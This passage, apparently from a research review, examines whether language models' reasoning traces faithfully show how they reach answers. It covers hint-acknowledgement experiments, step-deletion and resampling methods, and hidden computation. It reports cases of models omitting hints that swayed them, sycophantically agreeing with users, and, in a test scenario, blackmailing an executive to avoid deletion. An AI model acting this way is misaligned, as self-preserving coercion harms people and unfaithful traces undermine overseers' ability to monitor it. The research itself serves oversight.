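Those explanations came after the fact, but when Karvonen and colleagues turned on reasoning for the smaller model, they found traces that would mislead a reader in the same way. One prompt lists 14 television shows and asks the model to pick two for a short story. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its trace. The show was first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, though a reader of the trace would have predicted no change.

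In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, but in 29 of 30 responses the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of the 30 traces, it planned the geopolitics without considering how to portray him. In the other three, it treated Wilson's neutrality as a fact and ignored the user's premise. When the researchers gave the dictator an invented name, the model made him peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 responses.

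Traces may still help on average. Predictors scored 0.87 on runs with reasoning and 0.81 on runs without it. The score is the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues think the visible reasoning plausibly explains the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of runs contain different behaviours.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

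Many of the best-known experiments on traces are a version of this test in which the different input is the same question without a hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. If the trace from the second run argues for the answer from the facts of the question and never mentions the hint, a reader will expect the same answer without the hint. That prediction is wrong, because the model gave a different answer the first time.

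Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team wrote prompts that always put the correct option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and the bias reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the options' position.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six types of hint to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness.

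Acknowledgement rates are much higher for some later models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026, and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The acknowledgement rate in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

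DeepSeek R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the newer hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and the newer criterion for acknowledgement was broader. Much of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore be due to changes in method.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. One searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The other was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Overall, the first classified 82.6% of traces as acknowledging the hint, and the second 69.7%. The difference could be much larger for individual models, and it could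 change how they ranked by acknowledgment rate.

| Model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The two counts differed most for hints that cited a Stanford professor, at 97.3% on the looser count and 53.9% on the stricter one. In most of the disputed cases, the trace mentioned the professor but didn't treat the professor's opinion as a reason. The stricter count is more relevant to predicting the model. If a trace mentions the professor's opinion and then appears to derive the same answer independently, a reader will still expect that answer when the hint is removed.

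Even the stricter count covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model whose traces always attributed the answer to the hint would score 100%, but a reader couldn't use those traces to tell when the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader. They showed it another model's verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had added an opinion, and asked why the model had reached each verdict. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, although in half the cases the model gave the same verdict without that opinion.

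Readers who see only the final answer get less information about the hint. In a keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the search found such words in 93% of the traces and 0% of the final answers.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many numbers, so any account of it in ordinary sentences must leave things out. A trace that never mentions the professor might still describe other parts of the computation correctly. On this view, the trace is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being unfaithful. They don't claim that all traces are faithful.

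They support the objection with experiments on three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and repeat most of these on two larger ones. In one experiment, they replaced each trace that omitted the hint with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In another experiment, they trained a model further to make it unlearn individual steps of a trace, then checked whether the answer it gave without a trace had changed. For the smallest model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed that answer. These results suggest that many traces that omit the hint still contain something that matters to the answer.

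A third experiment measures whether the trace carries the hint's influence. The researchers compare the original question with the hinted one, and a trace written without the hint (the "plain trace") with one written under its influence but not mentioning it (the "hinted trace"). They then calculate two averages over many questions:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | hinted question, plain trace) − p(hinted answer | original question, plain trace)

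indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | original question, plain trace)

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three datasets. The hinted trace made the model more likely to give the hinted answer even after the researchers had removed the hint. This is good evidence that such a trace is not always a justification added after the model has already computed its answer.

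It doesn't make the trace any better for prediction, though. To calculate the indirect effect, the model is given the original question and a trace that argues for the hinted answer, which is also what a human reader has. The trace is likely to persuade both. But when the model gets the original question on its own, it writes a different trace and gives a different answer. The hint acted on p(trace | input), and the reader can't see that from the trace alone.

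Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether more samples would bring the hint to light. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the n that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for one of the small models, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. With a hint hidden in formatting tags or marked by black squares, extra samples made almost no difference to the small models.

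Occasional, random mentions of the hint would produce the same steady rise, although the paper argues that the rise fits incomplete reporting instead. If each trace independently had a one-in-seven chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 92% of the time. If the chance were one in 500, the figure would be only 3%, which would look like a flat line. Different rates of mention for different hints are therefore enough to explain the results.

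The language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. According to the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False reports are a serious problem here because a single one among 16 traces counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held, but that check doesn't cover the resampling result.

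Their distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces is still worth keeping. Omitting a hint doesn't prove that everything in the trace is false, and the experiments on indirect effects show that such traces can be part of how the model reaches its answer. Barez and colleagues, who count completeness among their four conditions for a faithful explanation, reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. The label matters less for counterfactual simulatability, because a reader who doesn't know about the hint will make the wrong prediction either way. Resampling could help, but only if the reader can run the model many times.

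### Training traces to support prediction

If traces leave out what a predictor needs, developers could reward models for including it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does this with a second language model, called the simulator, as the predictor. The model being trained answers a pair of questions, one with a hint and one without. The simulator sees the hinted question with the model's trace and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the question without the hint. The trace counts as faithful if this prediction is correct.

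When the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to write a trace that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. Each example's weight depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone. The reward doesn't favor following or ignoring hints, as long as the trace allows a correct prediction.

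Hase and Potts also avoid rewarding a model for claiming that every hint influenced it. Their score is the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced ones. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator identified 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the trained model's score was 35 points higher than the untrained model's at its best setting for reasoning effort.

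One of the ethics questions concerns a woman who ate the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it. The user says they think this was acceptable. Before training, the model agreed and wrote a trace that called the offence minor, with no sign that the user's opinion had affected the answer. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still agreed with the user, but a reader could now predict what it would have answered without the user's opinion.

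The gain in prediction accuracy was much smaller, about 2 points, when the changed input was a related question instead of the same question without a hint. Another language model wrote these related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept those on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer. The benefit of seeing the trace grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic questions and from 1.5 to 3 on one set of ethics questions. On the other ethics set and the law questions, accuracy rose only because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace. MMLU showed no improvement.

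The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an option, such as a note in the question that marks it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on related questions. The models seem to have learned to report a kind of influence they saw in training. This is useful if developers know what to look for, but it is much narrower than a general ability to write traces from which a reader can predict their behaviour.

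## Does each step have a meaning and a role that a reader can recognise?

The loan rule is decomposable because every row has a clear meaning and a clear role in the total. The visible parts of a reasoning trace are its steps. The step "25 + 144 = 169" in the triangle trace has an obvious meaning, and it seems to have a role too, because the model goes on to take the square root of 169.

A step could have its ordinary meaning but no role, or the reverse. The model may write 13 because it saw the 5-12-13 triangle many times in training, in which case the sum has its ordinary meaning but doesn't affect the answer. Or the token "169" could help the network in some way unrelated to adding squares. A trace meets the criterion only if its steps mean the same thing in the model's computation as they do in English, and readers can tell which later steps depend on them.

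### Can people tell which steps matter?

To find out whether people recognise these dependencies, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people a test of 50 questions. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They then deleted one step at a time, left the others in place, and had the model write a later step again. In their definition, a target step t depends on an earlier step c if

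M(question, steps 1 to t − 1) ≉ M(question, steps 1 to t − 1 without c),

where M gives the next sentence that the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable token, so randomness couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between.

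Each question showed the problem and the trace up to the target step, with four steps marked. Only one of the four changed the target when removed. Participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model then wrote in place of the target. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the higher-scoring half earned a bonus.

On average, participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A technical background, more education or experience with AI made no significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. The four-point advantage over guessing is very small but probably real, since it is about four times its standard error.

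Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that readers had a consistent but wrong idea of how Qwen3's steps fit together.

Poothe participants' judgments gave somewhat better accuracy than the typical individual's, but the pooled answers were still wrong more often than right. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. These majority choices were right on 10 questions, or 40%, compared with about six expected from guessing. The paper's body reports this 40%, but its abstract reports 42%, which is impossible because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Across all 50 questions, the most popular option was also right 40% of the time, or on 20 questions, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing.

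### The sprint problem

In one question from the test, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The task is to find his weekly total in metres.

| Step in the trace | Option |
|---|---|
| 1. Remarks that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2. Restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3. Names the goal, the weekly total | |
| 4. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
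| 5. Proposes to look at the components | D |
| 6. Repeats that he does three sprints per session, three times a week | |
| **Target:** "Each sprint is 60 meters." | |

The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the 60 metres. The model can still write the target step without B because the problem also gives the length of a sprint. Without C, it starts a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find".

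This is a narrow kind of dependence. A step counts as influential if removing it changes the next sentence, even if the model states the same fact in the sentence after that and reaches the same answer. Because the model always picks the most probable token, a slight shift in probabilities can change the first word and therefore the whole sentence.

On the other hand, a step that states a needed fact may not count as a cause of a later step if the trace repeats that fact. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target step multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's. Most participants understood the arithmetic and traced this to an earlier step, which stated that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. They were wrong because they didn't allow for the model repeating that fact just before the target, which meant it could do without the earlier copy.

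Easy problems make such repetition common. Both models solved all 15 problems, and each problem contains every number needed to solve it. The target steps also come from the first 20 steps of a trace, where models often restate the question. In a long proof, step 200 may contain a result that appears nowhere else, and its role could be much easier to see. Participants did agree on the right answer to some questions about calculations. In a problem about a dance class, for example, they correctly linked "16 divided by 4 is 4" to the earlier decision to calculate 25% of 16.

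A filler phrase can affect what a model writes later. In a problem about discounted glasses, the model reaches a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted its opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model skipped this check and began to state the total. Those opening words were the correct answer, but most participants had chosen a step that calculated a price. It's hard to see how anyone could have worked out the correct answer from what the steps say.

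The study didn't include solutions written by people, so nobody knows how well readers could predict which deletions would change a human writer's next sentence. Its results are strong evidence that readers can't predict the effect of deleting a step from the start of an easy trace, but weaker evidence that readers misunderstand how the model got its answer.

### Deleting, corrupting and resampling

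Well before this study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) measured the effect of traces by editing them, using several tests that later papers adopted. The researchers cut a trace short and made the model answer at once (early answering), inserted mistakes, or replaced the trace with filler such as dots. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text they had changed.

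Reliance on the trace varied considerably by task and didn't closely follow how much the trace improved accuracy. It was strongest on two sets of reasoning questions, AQuA and LogiQA, possibly because the models could not answer them well without a trace.

These tests are still in use. *CASE* (2026) scores models on 500 questions with the filler test, where the score is simply the proportion of answers that change:

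filler score = (number of questions whose answer changes) ÷ (number of questions).

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) removes steps and has the model predict again from the remaining text. The choice of filler for removed text affects the result, so Zaman and Srivastava use a single set of three dots rather than repeated filler, which gives less reliable measurements.

Early answering has a more basic weakness when researchers use it to judge single steps. A step can set the model on a better course without immediately improving the answer it would give if interrupted. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by resampling. They kept the trace up to a given step, let the model finish it 100 times, and recorded the answers. They then went back to just before that step, let the model continue another 100 times, and selected the continuations in which it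 wrote something with a different meaning at that point. The importance of the step is the distance between the two sets of answers:

importance(step) = D_KL[ p(answer | different step) ‖ p(answer | original step) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and a step raises the chance of the right one from 40% to 90%. That step's importance would be about 0.75.

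Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that turned back from an earlier approach, had the greatest effect on the answer. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but had less effect. However, calculations ranked highest when the effect was measured by early answering.

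One of the problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first moves towards an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually getting the right answer rises sharply. Making the model answer immediately at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this rise, because it hasn't done the conversion yet. It later gets 419,430 in decimal, calculates that this takes 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, and works out that leading zeros don't count. A reader could follow all of this, and the pivotal step's role in the trace matches its meaning in English.

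Such a step is harder to find by eye, and even the researchers' own methods agree only loosely. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measured how much each later sentence's token probabilities changed. The correlation between this measure and resampling averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. They consider this substantial for noisy measures of slightly different things, but one method's results for a trace would be a poor predictor of the other's. They also warn that blocking attention gives the network input unlike anything it normally handles. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied another of their attention measures to a 7-billion-parameter model and again found that many influential sentences contain planning or reflection, though attention alone doesn't show that a sentence affects what follows.

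These findings make the sprint problem less strange. "Let me break this down step by step" is a planning sentence, and readers may underestimate its importance if they dismiss it as padding.

### How edited traces mislead

Researchers usually insert text that the model would not have written at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in a scenario where an AI system handles a company's email. The system learns that an executive plans to delete it and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns.

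Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another trace, had effects close to zero on average. Often they didn't change what the model wrote next, or the model soon wrote something that overrode them. The researchers then sampled many continuations from the model itself and selected those that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. Testing only the handwritten sentences could have led to the wrong conclusion that the models' traces had little influence on them.

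A model may also restate deleted content a few lines later, such as a sentence about its plan, which makes the deletion seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the rest of the trace. They counted the attempts this took and measured importance using only traces without that content.

Removing the sentences that most readers would probably take as the motive for the blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", made almost no difference. These sentences appeared in some traces and disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in a choice between two options at even odds. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation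 plays no part, because a motive could influence the network without appearing in its text.

A step can even have the opposite effect from the one a reader would expect. When Qwen3-8B screened résumés for an IT job, sentences that noted an unrelated strength, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often lowered the chance of an interview. Lipton similarly warned that the sign of a weight in a linear model may surprise anyone who reads only its label. A step can also correlate strongly with an outcome while having little effect on it. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny effect because earlier steps had already determined the outcome.

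Sometimes the influence on an answer is spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but did not appear in the trace. They gave the model the same question without the hint and added longer and longer portions of each trace. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. So each step could look reasonable even though the hint had biased which steps the model wrote.

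The deletions by Levy and colleagues share one of these problems, since a trace with a missing sentence is also text that the model might never have produced. They avoid the problem of deleted content reappearing later only because they examine just the next sentence. A stricter version of the human test would use resampling to decide which step was the right answer.

### Steps that come after the answer is settled

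A step can't have much of a role in choosing the answer if the model has already settled on one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer from partial traces. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations; interrupted the model and forced an answer; and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

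On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the reader could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved together. The difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged noticeably behind the probe even on the harder questions.

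In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% at the start and never went below that. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly moves. These steps read as an uncertain search, which doesn't match the probe's results.

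In another trace on the same test, by contrast, step 38 seems to have had the meaning and role that a reader would give it. The question concerns a line of Python 3 code, and the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

Expressions of doubt are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, moments such as backtracking appear "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shows large shifts. But for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the researchers counted 2.0 such moments per 100 steps in traces where the probe showed constantly high confidence, and 4.5 in the others. The rate was about twice as high in the others, but the text still often expressed doubt when the probe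 showed none. The timing was also inconsistent. Doubt tended to follow a shift in the probe in some settings and precede it in others, and the pattern changed with the size of the window that the researchers used.

In smaller models, early commitment depends strongly on the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers forced an answer after every sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures combine very different tasks. The table gives the share of questions on which the forced answer never changed, ignoring brief flips.

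| Task | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 23.5% | 14.6% |

If a model picks the same tool before and after its reasoning, the reasoning wasn't necessary for that choice. In mathematics, the answer usually changed during the reasoning. Changes were more frequent on harder tests, including AIME 2026 and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, but between 32% and 67% of the tokens still came after the last change.

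Some of those tokens may still have been useful, because the last change of answer is visible only in hindsight. A student who checks a correct sum also writes several lines after reaching the final answer, and those lines would have mattered if the sum had been wrong. Stopping early on the basis of a probe gives better evidence, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on hindsight. This saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Boppana and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy.

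In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify individual idle steps. They ran nine open models on seven reasoning tests and used each model's internal layers to estimate the probability of the correct answer at each step. They counted a model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3. Commitment and the text agreed at a step if the model had committed and the answer had appeared in the text, or if neither had happened yet. Agreement averaged 61.9% of steps, and ranged from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test.

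In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the model kept writing after its internal estimate had stabilised. They add that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is close to circular, because they selected steps where the estimate barely moved. More convincing evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Their measure tracks the correct answer, so it can miss a model's early commitment to a wrong one.

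Readers would struggle to pick out steps written after the estimate had stabilised. Three language models given only the text rarely recognised these steps, and they labelled 82% of the inspected cases as the model committing to its answer too early. A sentence that works through an option looks the same whether or not the choice is still open.

The effect of a flawed step on the network also depends on the difficulty of the case. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou et al., 2025) inserted flawed reasoning into traces where Qwen3-4B judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. The model's internal activations soon returned to their earlier course on easy cases, but stayed shifted for many steps on hard ones. Some difference was to be expected, because the paper defined hard cases as those where flawed reasoning damaged the output.

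### Traces from the wrong maze

All of these methods measure whether a step has an effect, not whether it has the same meaning for the model as for a reader. Ordinary English is too ambiguous for a strict test of meaning, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes, with traces in which every line has one exact meaning.

The model has to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Its training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell, A* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the cell with the lowest total. A line such as "create 3 4 c5 c2" means the algorithm has added the cell at position (3, 4) to its list of cells to explore, five moves from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A program can check every line against the maze.

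The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group learned from correct traces. A second learned from swapped traces, each describing the search of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in the question. A third learned from paths alone. The table shows how often each group found a valid path.

| Training mazes → test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
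|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops → same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops → caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls → same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls → caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces did as well as those trained on correct ones in most tests, and sometimes far better, although the program never found a valid trace among their correct solutions. The lines they wrote didn't describe the maze in the question, so they could not have had their A* meaning. Yet producing them, or learning to produce them, still helped greatly compared with no trace. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only a small share of the training traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%.

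Training on correct traces didn't guarantee that the model would use traces as A* does. Within the range of trace lengths seen in training, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace, but on the longest problems only 51.8% did. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on randomly placed walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corridor model's traces stayed valid under the same training, so such training doesn't always make traces less valid.

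Swapped traces don't always help, either. In the school-maths experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, models trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than models trained with none. It is unclear why the mazes turned out differently. The trace lines may give the network extra forward passes for computing, or they may store something useful in a form that A* doesn't define. The second explanation would fit the argument by Levy and colleagues in *State over Tokens* that the tokens carry the state of a computation.

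Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the same kinds of data. They note that these results are harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown. The model is still small, at eight billion parameters, and fine-tuning on mazes is very different from the training of a general reasoning model.

The maze results show that a trace can improve accuracy without meaning what it appears to mean, so better accuracy does not prove that a trace is meaningful, whatever the model's size. The results are much weaker evidence that the steps of large models are meaningless. In larger models, changing the content of a step often changes what follows in a sensible way, as with the decision to convert a base-16 number or the discovery about Python 3. These models also learned from vast amounts of ordinary text, in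 which "the square root of 169 is" usually comes before 13, whereas the network trained on swapped traces never saw a maze whose trace was related to its solution, so it had no examples from which to learn such a connection.

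## How much computation stays hidden between one token and the next?

Decomposability also requires an explanation for each of a model's calculations. In the triangle trace, the model runs a forward pass between "the square root of 169 is" and "13", and none of that computation appears in the trace. Even if every step had its ordinary meaning and a recognisable role, the calculation behind each token would still need an explanation.

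### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95 within a single forward pass. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from "features", components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and worked out how the features influenced one another.

Researchers found that the network added two numbers by running two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

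When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That description was wrong. The case is good evidence that one token can hide a calculation with several parts, and that this calculation may differ from the one a reader would assume. It is not an example of an unfaithful trace, because the model wrote no trace for this sum and gave its explanation only afterwards.

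Both halves of the hidden calculation are understandable once found, but finding them took specialised tools. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, the fifth layer can use what the fourth layer computed there and at every earlier position. It cannot use what the twentieth layer computed at an earlier position, because information only moves up through the layers and forward through the text. A chain of calculations that each depend on the previous result can therefore go through each layer only once, however long the text is. The network produces a token at the top of the stack, and only that token goes back to the first layer.

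In one pass, a transformer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in series. If a problem needs a longer series, the intermediate results have to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues made this argument informally in 2025. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned it into a quantity that can be calculated.

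They draw on a branch of theoretical computer science that studies which problems need long chains of calculation. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time are too hard for any circuit with few serial steps. One example is planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. But it is hard to tell whether a particular question needs a long chain, because a network may have memorized the answer in training or may do in parallel what people do in sequence. For example, the school method for 36 + 59 requires adding the ones before the tens, but Haiku worked on both parts of the answer at once.

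### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first break a network down into a *circuit* of very simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The *depth* of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f:

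depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ].

The circuit must not be vastly larger than the network. Without this limit, a huge table of precomputed answers would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

Adding up many numbers takes little depth, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one total remains. Four numbers take two rounds and 1,024 numbers take ten. In general, n numbers take log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

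The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **9** |

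The units in the first layer have only one input each, so they do no addition. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs at the same time, adds the four products in two rounds and applies the ReLU. The whole network performs 47 operations, but its longest chain has nine. By the same method, the loan rule has a depth of at most five: one round of multiplications, three rounds to add five numbers, and the comparison with 40.

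*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain in the circuit that doesn't pass through any point counted as readable. In an ordinary language model the tokens are the readable points, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this depth by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with the text at its maximum length.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (at most) |
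|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text makes even less difference. The smallest model's depth is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps. If that model writes a trace of 10,000 tokens, its longest possible chain is about 45 million steps, with a human-readable token at least every 4,490 steps.

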